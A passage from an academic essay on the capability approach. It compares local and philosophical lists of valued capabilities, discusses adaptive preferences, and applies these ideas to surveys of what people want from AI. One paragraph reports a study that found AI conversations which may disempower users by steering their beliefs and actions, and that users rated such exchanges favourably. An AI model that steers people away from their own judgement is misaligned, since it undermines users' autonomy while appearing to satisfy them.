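The Malawi list has nothing under religion or under beauty and environment. By this lenient standard, it matches five of Alkire's seven headings (71 per cent) and seven of Nussbaum's ten (70 per cent), so it gives no reason to prefer Alkire's list to Nussbaum's or the reverse. Two very different philosophical theories fit the women's answers about equally well, probably because any sensible list of broad headings would.

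Loose matching can make a disagreement with Nussbaum's list look like agreement. Many South Africans valued clothes, cars and sport partly for status. A coder might put status under affiliation, since both involve other people's respect. But Nussbaum's item is about being respected as an equal, and people who want status usually want to rank above others.

Researchers can also build agreement in by starting with prepared categories. The number of local items with no close match on the central list shows a pattern:

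| Local list | Where the headings came from | Items with no close match |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Researchers supplied the items, and respondents approved them | 0 of 12 |
| Florence | A researcher drafted them from earlier lists, and children could add to them | 1 of 14 |
| Malawi | Women's groups made their own lists, which researchers merged | 7 of 26 |

Across the three studies, the lists fit Nussbaum's less well when people had more freedom to name the items. Three studies are too few to establish this relationship, and the Malawi list is also more detailed, which leaves more items to place. But one would expect this pattern if prepared categories accounted for some of the agreement.

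Prepared lists also tend to change little during fieldwork. The Florence list kept its original fourteen headings. Clark compared a theory-based list of educational capabilities by the researcher Wilson-Strydom with the version she produced after fieldwork, and found few substantive changes and much identical wording. The only apparent addition was "receiving respect from others". According to Biggeri and colleagues, Nussbaum's list changed little when she moved its foundation from Aristotle's philosophy to a form of political liberalism that involved years of discussion across cultures. When a researcher starts with a list and listens for confirmation, a lack of changes is weak evidence that people agree with it, though all three lists may have been nearly right to begin with.

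In the research in Tanzania and Malawi, separate teams analysed the interviews from each country and drew up their own lists, ten attributes for Malawi and eight for Tanzania, before comparing results. The similarity they found between the two countries is therefore more convincing than if one team had coded all the interviews with a single set of headings. However, both teams' interviewers had asked about subjects that mattered in earlier studies, including religion, relationships and health. This may be why faith has its own heading in their list but not in Greco's, although both studies took place partly in Malawi.

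Agreeing that a suggested item matters is weaker evidence of what people value than naming it themselves. The clearest figures are Clark's on education in the 2001 South African survey. When people named essentials in their own words, almost 42 per cent in the township of Kwanonqaba mentioned education, compared with around 5 per cent in Murraysburg and Khubus. When interviewers asked about it directly, 97.4 per cent in Murraysburg and everybody in Khubus called it necessary. The large difference between the township and the two villages appeared only when people answered without prompting.

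The villagers probably did think education was necessary, even though it was not among their first four answers. But a government that saw only the second set of figures would conclude that schools were as pressing a concern in Khubus as in Kwanonqaba. Future surveys could check how readily people say yes by including a few items that no theorist considers necessary, such as owning a car. If 90 per cent approved of those too, 95 per cent support for freedom or respect would be much weaker evidence that people consider them necessary.

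The best evidence for a match comes from capabilities that people in different places raised themselves, in studies with different methods. Health meets this standard because the Malawian and Senegalese groups, many of the children in Florence and the South African respondents all named it. Close relationships also meet it, although they ranked lower in South Africa, where the question was about bare essentials. Support for safety and respect is somewhat weaker, because people approved of them more often than they raised them themselves. The evidence for concern for other species, play and political participation is weaker still.

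Agreement on items can also hide disagreement about their importance, as it did with leisure in Florence. Nussbaum can accept some of this disagreement because she doesn't rank her ten items, but she insists on a minimum of each.

Some people reject this condition. A 64-year-old woman in urban Tanzania said of love at home that "it gives me a very good life even if I don't eat". In a comparison of lists, she would count as valuing both love and food, as Nussbaum does. But Nussbaum would say that a woman who goes hungry lacks something her government owes her, however much her family loves her. The woman may have meant only that love helps her bear hunger, or she may have grown used to having little. If she meant what she said, she disagrees with Nussbaum about what the list is for, even though they agree on what belongs on it.

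## Who has the last word when a local list and a fixed list differ

A researcher who finds an important capability missing from a community's list has to decide whether to add it. The best reason for adding it is that people may have adjusted their values to what they could get. If women leave safety at home off their list because they think beatings are part of marriage, a researcher who accepts the list will ignore violence in the places where people are most used to it.

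### How preferences adapt

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" and compared the process to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Conradie and Robeyns (2013), in *Aspirations and human development interventions*, explain that Elster had in mind a process in which wanting something out of reach is painful, and a person unconsciously relieves the pain by ceasing to want it.

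Elster's definition concerns only how a preference forms, so it also covers a man who stops wanting a yacht. Nussbaum's covers only people who do not want an item on the central list because ignorance, injustice or blind habit has shaped their wishes. A woman who never thought of going to school, because no girl in her village went, fits Nussbaum's definition but not Elster's, since she has not given up a wish.

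Nussbaum gives three cases from India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women simply had to put up with it. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men, although the women did heavier work, and denied them promotion. She did not protest, and she did not think it wrong that her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After the programme, they kept flies off their food and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

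The women in Andhra Pradesh mainly lacked information, and once they had it they changed their minds. Jayamma, however, already knew exactly what the kiln paid her. Nussbaum says Jayamma saw no point in getting upset about something she could not change, but she could still have preferred equal pay if somebody had offered it. Whether she had stopped wanting equal pay or only stopped expecting it, she would probably not have mentioned wages to an interviewer who asked what mattered in life, and the interviewer could not have told from her silence which was true.

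### Whether poor people's stated values are distorted

These cases show that adaptation happens, but they don't show how often. Clark (2007), in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, concludes from the available evidence that adaptation is not ubiquitous. He also finds some evidence that, where it occurs, it is far less damaging than the form theorists discuss.

Conradie and Robeyns report on a group of women in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town, who voiced their aspirations, examined them together and then acted on them. The researchers found no sign that the women had lowered their aspirations to fit their circumstances, but suggest that the programme's months of reflection and action may explain this. The result is therefore encouraging for long discussions but provides little evidence about a one-hour survey.

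The evidence from the 2001 South African survey is more mixed. Clark and Qizilbash, in *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, report that some respondents set very tough standards for calling anybody poor. Shack dwellers accepted lower standards of housing, but housing was still the essential that respondents named most often. If the shack dwellers had adapted, they had lowered their idea of how much was enough but still considered housing essential. A local list may therefore be a better guide to which material needs matter than to where the poverty line should be. The survey is less reassuring about whether a local list would reflect unequal treatment. A leaking roof bothers anyone who sleeps under it, but Jayamma needed some idea of fair pay before she could object to her wages.

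The South African survey questioned each person only once. Researchers would learn more by following the same people over time. Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to study how people adapt to their own past experience.

Conradie and Robeyns also describe aspirations as a staircase, in which people often raise their hopes only after reaching the previous step. An aim that looks impossible today may appear on their list in five years, so a modest list would be a poor basis for a permanent one even if it is accurate now.

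### When an outsider may doubt a preference

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to say when outsiders may reasonably question what people want. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, she calls a preference adaptive only if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing.
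- The person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Suppose a woman always eats last and takes the smallest portion. If she is badly undernourished, her preference meets the first condition. If she formed it in a household where food was short and custom put men first, it meets the second. Whether it meets the third depends on what she would do if there were plenty of food and she had talked the custom over with other women. If a well-fed woman eats last out of politeness, her preference does not meet the first condition, so an outsider has no reason to interfere.

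Khader does not require the preference to be unconscious or irrational, and she doesn't think it makes a person less autonomous. She also warns outsiders against treating a choice among bad options as a sign of what somebody really wants, overlooking a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone, and mistaking an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. In her example of a forced trade-off, a woman who still cares about her health risks infection with HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger the husband she depends on for income and physical security.

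The reviewer objects that it is odd to call a woman's preference adaptive if she has chosen sensibly among terrible options, because there is nothing wrong with the preference. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) goes further and argues that the worry about adaptive preferences relies on a questionable concept of preference. A woman can be reconciled to her life and still prefer a better one. Whether or not interviewers call a woman's preference adaptive, they should not doubt what she values before asking what she would choose if her husband, her income or the law were different.

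Khader proposes that outsiders start from a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. This is more respectful than correcting their list from a distance. But her first condition still requires some standard of flourishing, so her approach implicitly relies on a short fixed list. Her third condition is a prediction that an outsider may get wrong and may be able to test only by changing the woman's circumstances. Khader admits that people who do not prefer to flourish, even after deliberation, are hard cases for her theory.

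### How much Nussbaum lets desire count

Nussbaum takes a position between two extremes, which she calls subjective welfarism and platonism. Under subjective welfarism, all existing preferences count equally and policy should add them up, so Jayamma's acceptance of low pay would be a reason to leave her wages alone. Under platonism, what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. Nussbaum thinks this shows too little respect for experience, including the satisfaction that the women in Andhra Pradesh felt with their cleaner village.

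In practice, her position is closer to the second. She bases the central list on an argument about human dignity, and says that a habituated preference not to have one of its items "will not count in the social choice function". An equally habituated preference to have the item will count. Desire has a smaller role in her account, helping to discover what belongs on the list and adding some support to the argument for it.

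Property rights are Nussbaum's best example of discovery. Earlier versions of the list barely mentioned them, because she associated them with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. Women in India then told her how much holding land in their own names mattered to them, and she decided that her thinking had been muddled. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on the item on other species, while some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item a romantic luxury when people were suffering. Nussbaum grants that the question is unresolved and that this should lower confidence in the item, but she keeps it.

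Nussbaum's main evidence that people support the central capabilities is that those who gain them do not want to lose them. Women who have learned to read do not wish to become illiterate again, and Vasanti, who left her husband, now helps other battered women go to the police. Some women do return to traditional lives. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted having given up the veil, but she vehemently opposed a campaign to make every woman wear one. Nussbaum concludes that women like Khala change how they live without wanting to take the choice away from others.

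This argument is persuasive about literacy and safety, but it proves less than Nussbaum needs. People who have owned a car also rarely want to go back to walking, yet few would call a car a basic entitlement for that reason. Nussbaum also infers that regimes that deny health, security or liberty will be unstable. Gasper (2014), in *Logos, Pathos and Ethos in Martha C. Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach*, finds this inference surprisingly optimistic, and many oppressive governments have lasted for generations.

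A more serious difficulty is deciding which desires count as informed. Nussbaum trusts people's judgements most when they are equals, free from intimidation, able to learn about the world and secure against desperate want. These conditions are sensible, and she recognises that they overlap with the list, but few of the communities that researchers have interviewed meet them. Someone defending the list can therefore dismiss a poor village's disagreement as distorted by its circumstances, but will seldom question its agreement on the same grounds.

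### Whose judgement counts

The feminist philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Alison Jaggar focus on this problem. Okin argued in 2003 that parts of Nussbaum's central list seem to owe more to the outlook of a highly educated Western woman than to conversations with poor women in India. Jaggar argued in 2006 that Nussbaum never makes clear who the "we" is that decides which desires are informed. If the philosopher decides, she counts agreement as support for her view and treats disagreement as a sign of adaptation.

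Both objections assume that a person who makes claims on behalf of others should be answerable to them, especially when she has much more power than they do. Alkire's related complaint is that, because the list is one author's, it is unclear how anyone who disagreed could get it changed.

Gasper gives an example of how disagreement can be overlooked. Nussbaum holds that religious celibates would rationally want the sexual opportunities they turn down, because their abstinence has meaning only if they could have chosen otherwise. Gasper replies that many hermits may disagree. He also finds her criterion of a decent human life rather vague, and the total of ten items on her list a little contrived.

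Nussbaum has a partial answer. She has consulted women's groups designed to avoid hierarchy, and she changed her mind about property. She also lets each nation set its own thresholds. But she herself decided that the women were right about property, and that the South Asian participants' doubts were not enough to remove other species from her list. Okin and Jaggar seem correct that this leaves the people concerned as advisers.

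However, their objection does not show that any particular item is wrong, and it applies equally to a local list that a few landowning men have drawn up. Critics have also faced criticism. The review of Khader's book reports that she counts Okin, along with Nussbaum, among prominent Western feminists who portray women as mere victims of their cultures.

### Philosophers as participants in democracy

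In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), Rutger Claassen defends philosophers who write lists. He calls Sen's view the democratic position and Nussbaum's the philosophical one, and separates two complaints about the philosophical position. The epistemological complaint is that a philosopher may not know enough to write a good list, and the political complaint is that she has no right to impose one. A philosopher can answer the first complaint by being modest and doing years of fieldwork, but that doesn't answer the second.

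Claassen then argues that the democratic position also needs philosophy, including a theory of democracy. Anyone who wants the public to choose has to say who belongs to the public, what counts as a fair discussion, and whether a majority may exclude a minority from the next discussion. A democrat who answers that every adult must be able to speak safely and understand the issue has committed herself to some safety, education and political freedom before the first meeting.

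This is a good argument for a few capabilities but a much weaker one for the rest of Nussbaum's list, since people can hold a fair discussion without first agreeing on the value of play or of concern for other species.

Claassen's other main claim is that democrats wrongly assume a philosopher's list would bypass democracy. A philosopher can publish a list as a proposal that citizens are free to adopt, amend or ignore. He even considers the philosophical position more respectful of democracy than its rival. Ironically, he notes, philosophers who carefully connect their lists to public debates and empirical evidence may attract more political criticism. This may be because they then appear to speak for the public and not just for themselves.

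Whether Claassen is right about bypassing depends on how the list is used. Citizens can ignore a list that appears only in a book. But Nussbaum wants constitutions to protect the central capabilities, and says certain opportunities should be "beyond the whim of majoritarian politics". Once a court enforces an item, citizens can no longer simply ignore it. They may have voted for the constitution, which gives the item a democratic origin, but people born later did not.

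Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, considers the division between philosophical and democratic camps counterproductive for anyone who wants to use the capability approach. He thinks the philosophical camp exaggerates how much theory is needed to select capabilities, while the democratic camp could learn from problems that philosophers raise. He would look for ways philosophy can strengthen democratic processes, rather than for ways to make philosophers' lists more democratic.

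In a village meeting, a philosopher following this advice might point out that "a good family" could mean affection or obedience, or that nobody has spoken for the tenants, but she would leave the choice to the participants. This division of labour suits most local projects, where confusion and missing voices are common and a philosopher has no special knowledge of what people need. It does not settle what to do if the discussion is clear, everybody has spoken, and the group still leaves out something the philosopher thinks essential.

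### A human rights core with public additions

Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard developed a compromise for measuring inequality in Britain, first for the Equalities Review, an official inquiry that reported in 2007, and later for the Equality and Human Rights Commission. They took a minimum core of capabilities from international human rights treaties, then refined and supplemented it through deliberative consultation with members of the general public and people from groups at high risk of discrimination or disadvantage. The resulting framework for adults has ten domains, including life, health, physical security, legal security, family and social life, and participation, influence and voice.

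Under this arrangement, governments had already accepted the core when they ratified the treaties, and the public had a say in what else belonged and how to describe it. A majority that disliked a minority could not remove that minority's legal protection from the measure. Consulting people at risk of discrimination separately also made it harder for the general public's concerns to crowd out theirs.

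The drawback is that participants could not revise the core. This seems acceptable in Britain, where voters can elect a government that would renegotiate or leave a treaty, although few would do so over a list of indicators. It is harder to defend where a dictator signed the treaty, though the dictator's opponents may be glad that they can appeal to it.

### A stable core with repeated studies

Alkire's proposal puts more weight on change. In *Measuring Chronic Poverty & Capability*, she considers how to measure poverty that lasts for years, which requires researchers to return to the same places several times. They could not compare results across visits if they measured only what people cared about at each one, but a measure that never changed might have little to do with what people now value.

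She proposes that researchers first choose dimensions and indicators of capabilities whose lasting absence would count as chronic poverty, and then find out in each wave which of these the participants value most. An item that people give low priority in one wave can stay in the measure if they have valued it before and may do so again. If people begin to value something new, researchers add it to later waves. Researchers also include the priorities in the data set so that readers can see how they change.

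Suppose 80 per cent of villagers name clean water as a priority in the first survey. The council lays a pipe, and three years later only 10 per cent name it. If the pipe failed two years after that, researchers who had dropped the question about water would miss the failure. Under Alkire's rule, researchers keep asking about water and also record that people had stopped worrying about it for the time being.

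The rule requires that people have valued an item at some time, so it offers no obvious way to add a capability that nobody has ever mentioned. The dimensions researchers start with therefore matter a great deal. Alkire gives a possible set from the economists Gustav Ranis and Frances Stewart, which includes political freedom, leisure conditions and mental well-being. Researchers who start with that set will at least ask about those topics.

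Repeated participation is also slow. Alkire describes Sungi, a Pakistani nongovernmental organisation that helps villages write development plans. Forming a partnership with a village takes six to twelve months. The community then spends a day or two reviewing what it has learned and choosing priorities, and if men and women have met separately, they negotiate a compromise. Sungi had completed 119 such plans when Alkire wrote. A national survey team could not do this everywhere, but it could do it in a small sample of places and ask everyone else the standard questions.

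### A village that leaves out political participation

Suppose the small farmers in a village spend two days drawing up a list of what they value. It includes health, water, a reliable income, schooling, worship and peace between neighbours. Nobody mentions voting, speaking at meetings or influencing the district council, and a visiting researcher has to decide what to do about these omissions.

| Whose approach | What the researcher would do about political participation |
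|---|---|
| Nussbaum | Keep it as a constitutional right whatever the villagers say, and leave them free not to use it |
| Sen | Raise the omission in an open discussion with good information and outside views, and keep the list open to change |
| Khader | Find out whether its absence harms the villagers, and whether they would want it in better conditions |
| Okin and Jaggar | Ask who was at the meeting and who interpreted it, before claiming to know better |
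| Claassen | Argue publicly for including it, as one voice in the democratic process |
| Byskov | Help the villagers examine the omission, and leave the choice to them |
| Burchardt and Vizard | Include it because human rights law does, and let the villagers add to the core |
| Alkire | Keep measuring it if people have valued it before and may again, and record its present low priority |

Nearly all these approaches give the researcher a reason to go back and ask why nobody mentioned participation. Several answers are possible:

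- "We vote already." Conradie and Robeyns point out that people asked about their aspirations are unlikely to name what they have fully secured. The villagers value participation, and the researcher can add it without overruling anyone.
- "It never changes anything." This could be adaptation, or an accurate description of the district council. The researcher could ask whether they would take part if the council had to answer them.
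- "The landlord's cousin was in the room." The list is unreliable, and the researcher should hold separate meetings or interview people alone.
- "We would rather leave politics to the elders." If women, tenants and young people say the same in private, and still say it after hearing the arguments on both sides, this is a real disagreement.

Only the last answer requires a choice between the villagers and Nussbaum, and that choice depends on what the list is for. If a charity is deciding how to spend a small grant, it should follow the villagers and build the well. Citizenship classes that nobody wants would waste money and be fairly insulting. This is consistent with Nussbaum's view, since she does not require anyone to use their right to vote.

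The villagers' list is not a good enough reason for the government to stop holding elections in the district. If it did, their preference for the elders would bind the few who disagree, the children who were not at the meeting, and the villagers themselves if they later changed their minds. They would also have lost the usual way to reverse the decision and might not get another chance, whereas a community that leaves play off its list can add it the next year.

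It seems reasonable to let communities have the last word on their priorities, but not on the few capabilities they need to revise those priorities. These capabilities include political participation, basic education, freedom of speech and enough physical safety to speak at a meeting. Most of Sen's case for public reasoning also depends on them.

Nussbaum would find this too narrow. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas justifies women's freedom from abuse as a precondition of political participation, and she says his argument is too indirect and puts things in the wrong order. Nussbaum is surely right that beating a woman is wrong whether or not it keeps her away from a meeting, but the indirect argument has a practical advantage, because villagers who reject Nussbaum's account of human dignity can still accept that nobody should be afraid to speak when they next discuss the list.

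## Surveying users to set targets for the benefits of AI

AI companies and the United Nations have recently asked tens of thousands of people what they hope for and expect from AI. Before the answers can guide the design of a product, somebody has to turn them into benefit targets, which are stated improvements in people's lives that the makers or regulators of an AI system aim for and measure. Suppose an assistant helps people who look after a disabled relative. Its developer might aim to raise the share of these carers who could take an evening off each week from 30 to 40 per cent within two years. This target specifies who should benefit, what they should be able to do and how many of them should be able to do it, so anybody can check later whether it was met.

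### Satisfaction scores and usage figures

Satisfaction scores and usage figures can rise without users' lives getting any better. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI was shaping someone's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that the person stopped exercising independent judgement. It found the potential for severe cases in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, so a developer who aimed only to satisfy users could encourage such exchanges.

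How much people use AI is no better a guide to its benefits. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and "capability", which here means how capable people feel, not what they have a real opportunity to do.

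Of the four measures, only feeling capable fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Everyone in the study used Claude, so these figures can't show whether Claude caused the fall, but a developer who tracked only hours of use would have missed it.

### A formal account of benefit

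London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to define what it means for an AI system to benefit somebody. They begin with a person's resources, her characteristics (such as health and skills) and the society she lives in. Together these determine which combinations of functionings she could achieve. Two groups of combinations matter most:

- Her "real freedom" consists of the combinations that keep her at or above a minimum level of each basic capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten.
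- Her "maximal life plans" are the best combinations by her own considered values. A combination belongs here if no other available one does at least as well on all her goals and better on at least one.

An AI system provides a meaningful benefit if it improves a person's access to the basic capabilities or to her best available lives. For instance, a shopkeeper who cannot afford custom software might build a website by giving an AI system plain-language instructions, for a business that is central to her plans. A system provides only a weak benefit if the options it adds affect neither the basic capabilities nor those best lives. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music without the user picking up a phone. Many people would find this convenient, but it would not advance anything they care about much.

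The model also sets two conditions for a system to treat a person permissibly. The system must leave her at least one way of living above the minimum levels. And for each of the best lives she could have had before, she must still be able to have one at least as good by her own values.

An invented case shows how the second condition differs from maximising a score. Ruth, a retiree, cares about seeing her grandchildren and painting, and rates each possible week on both. She can have a week rated (3, 1), with many visits and little painting, or one rated (1, 3). If paperwork fills her time, she gets (1, 1). The first two are her best lives, because neither beats the other on both goals. An assistant that does the paperwork makes (3, 2) possible and leaves (1, 3) available, which is a meaningful benefit.

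Now suppose that her children install a monitoring system instead. The family then visits more, which makes (4, 1) possible, but Ruth feels too closely watched to paint, so (1, 3) is no longer possible. Her highest total rises from 4 to 5, but the system still fails the second condition because no remaining week is at least as good as (1, 3) on both goals.

Ruth did not buy the monitoring system and may never operate it. London and Heidari explicitly include people like her, along with job applicants whom screening software rejects without their knowledge. A survey of customers would miss many of these people.

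The model requires knowledge of people's considered values, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. They see the model as complementing procedures that consult the people concerned, so a survey could supply some of this knowledge. Because they treat a person's values as fixed, the model doesn't cover an assistant that gradually changes what Ruth wants, and it can't detect an adaptive preference that she has come to hold sincerely.

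### The United Nations survey

In its *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), the UN's development agency, UNDP, applied its usual concern with people's choices to AI. According to a summary by the civil society project CADE, also titled *Human Development Report 2025*, the report's central argument is that AI should expand human freedoms and capabilities, not simply automate tasks.

UNDP commissioned the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* for the report. The survey covered 21 countries and 36 languages, with about 1,000 respondents in each country and 21,214 in all. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, by telephone everywhere except Germany and the United States, where people answered online. Telephone interviews can reach people who have never used a chatbot or the internet, but they miss anyone without a phone.

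About 20 per cent of respondents already used AI. About two-thirds of those in countries with low, medium and high human development expected to use it in education, health and work. IISD, a policy research institute, reports that half of respondents thought their jobs could be automated, while six in ten expected AI to affect their employment positively.

UNDP matches education, health and work to the three dimensions of its Human Development Index, so governments can relate the answers to statistics they already have. However, the survey is better evidence of what people expect than of what the targets should be. A ministry can learn from it that a farmer expects to use AI for health, but not what she wants to be able to do, or whether she would have put safety or friendship first.

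### Interviews with Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, came closer to Clark's open question. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. The 80,508 participants lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages.

The interviewer had a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. According to Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay, it began by asking what people had last used AI for. It then asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Later questions asked whether AI had taken a step towards that vision, and how its development might conflict with what the person valued. Claude sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories:

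| What people most wanted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

People who began by talking about productivity often gave a different reason when Claude followed up by asking what being more productive would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family. Alkire's facilitators used similar questions to move discussions from goats to health.

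The coding then hid some of what the follow-ups had uncovered. No category is specifically about relationships with other people. "Time freedom" combines seeing family and friends with hobbies, travel and rest, while "personal transformation" includes companionship along with therapy and better health. The coding also allowed only one main wish per person. Half of the respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview, but only 11.1 per cent were classified under time freedom. A developer could use either number, and the first makes speed look far more important.

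People could voice more than one concern, and the most common were unreliability (26.7 per cent), jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9 per cent). Anthropic found that hopes and fears often went together. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. One South Korean user had talked to Claude during a difficult period with a friend, and wrote afterwards, "I should have talked with that friend, not you."

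Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The follow-up it describes is mostly further research, including the wellbeing study and work on the economic effects that people feared. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* adds that the company turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Measuring wellbeing over time is a sensible response to people who say they want to live better and not just work faster. To set a benefit target, the company would also have to announce what improvement it is aiming for.

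### A survey of the American public

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned the Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who did not use AI. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases was the most common choice (48 per cent), followed by helping people with disabilities (36 per cent). Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least chosen.

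Medical progress looked much less prominent in the interviews with users, where it fell mainly under societal transformation, the main wish of only 9.4 per cent. But the two groups were different people and were asked different questions. The magic-wand question asked what AI would do "for you", which may lead people to think of their own daily tasks. A healthy person can hope that AI will cure cancer without giving that as an answer. The number of choices also differed. The results therefore don't show that Claude users care less about disease than other people do.

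Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. Anthropic presents the results as a baseline for later surveys and connects them to policy proposals it had already announced, such as mandatory independent safety testing.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Global Dialogues

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) led more directly to decisions. The company, which makes ChatGPT, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help it revise the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria OpenAI had written and added their own.

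OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company developed proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested new wording. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

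OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company published an account of this process and released the data. It acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs a broader survey called Global Dialogues. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes responses from thousands of people in more than 70 countries, which the organisation releases as open data. According to the organisation's *Global Dialogues*, research laboratories, companies and governments can submit their own questions. The organisation wants the answers to inform particular decisions about AI and help others build evaluations. This helps the results reach people with power, but it also lets those people choose some of the subjects.

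Agnew, its research director, reports that nearly one person in five considered it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, while only a little over one in ten would personally consider it if the technology were advanced enough. The survey asked separately about what people would allow and what they want, much as the Florence interviewers asked children about children in general and about their own lives. A developer should not treat the first figure as a measure of demand for AI partners.

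### Judging the consultations by the steps of fieldwork

The table compares four of these exercises on the choices that mattered in Pakistan, South Africa, Florence and Malawi.

| Consultation | Who took part | Subject and form of the questions | Who made the categories | Who decided what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN survey | 21,214 people in 21 countries | Expected use and effects of AI; structured interviews | The survey's designers | Governments and other readers of the report |
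| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 Claude users | What AI could do for them; open questions with follow-ups | Anthropic, using Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 Americans, users and non-users | Hopes and fears about AI; choices from lists | The survey's designers | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's consultation | About 1,000 people who could read English | Which answers a model should give; rankings with reasons | OpenAI, partly using AI models | OpenAI |

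Leaving out non-users affects the results. In the Public Record, 70 per cent of people who did not use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it at work every day. Anthropic recognises that its interviews covered active users who had already found Claude valuable. These users were also concentrated in rich countries. About 38,000 of the roughly 80,000 lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The fieldwork suggests also publishing each group's priorities separately, even when the sample is perfectly representative. In Florence, the pooled ranking concealed how much more important leisure was to children from developing countries.

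All four exercises asked about AI. That is reasonable for a company that wants to improve a product, but a person who has just described her last use of a chatbot will probably think of things a chatbot can do. Robeyns criticised Clark's question about "things" because it invited answers about commodities, and the same objection applies here. An interviewer could begin by asking what the person would like to be able to do or be, then ask what prevents it, and only then mention AI. This suggestion is an inference from development fieldwork, and a company could test it cheaply by using each question order with half its respondents.

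Anthropic's interviews began with open questions, so people could raise subjects the company had not expected. OpenAI's participants could write their own reasons and criteria, but only about prompts OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI says this selection shaped the feedback. If no prompt concerned loneliness, for example, a participant who thought chatbots made people lonely had no obvious place to say so.

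Claude both asked the questions and coded the answers, which made 80,508 interviews manageable. But Claude could misunderstand a remark during the interview and repeat the mistake when coding it. To help catch such errors, people who speak each language could code samples of the answers for comparison with Claude's coding. Some respondents could also see their category and correct it, much as Alkire's facilitators took their conclusions back to the women in Pakistan.

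On Crocker's scale, both companies offered consultative participation, since people gave opinions and the company decided. OpenAI had a reason to keep the decision, because its reviewers considered risks that no participant could see from a single prompt, such as mass political manipulation. But OpenAI could have told participants about those risks and let them reconsider, as Sen's idea of public reasoning would require. OpenAI itself says that people judged the answers without weighing such trade-offs, and that better methods would give them more context and time.

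### An invented survey about time and friendship

In a hypothetical survey, a company asks 1,000 users of its assistant what they want from it. Of these, 40 per cent say they want to save time and 3 per cent say they want friendship. The company then asks the same users how important friendship is in their lives, and 90 per cent call it important.

At least 300 of the 400 people who asked for more time also called friendship important, since only 100 respondents did not. The company asks three more questions to find out how the answers are related.

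| Question | Answers | Target it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What do you want from the assistant? | 400 of 1,000 name saving time, and 30 name friendship | Cut the hours users spend on routine tasks |
| How important is friendship in your life? | 900 of 1,000 call it important | Help users to have close friends |
| What would you do with the time you saved? (asked of the 400) | 180 would see friends or family, 120 would rest and 100 would work more | Give users more free hours they can spend as they choose |
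| Can you see your friends as much as you would like? (asked of the 900) | 650 can, and 250 cannot | Help the 250 who lack the opportunity |
| What, if anything, should the assistant do about it? (asked of the 250) | 150 want help finding time or arranging to meet, 40 want the assistant's company and 60 want it to stay out of the matter | Make meeting easier for those who want help |

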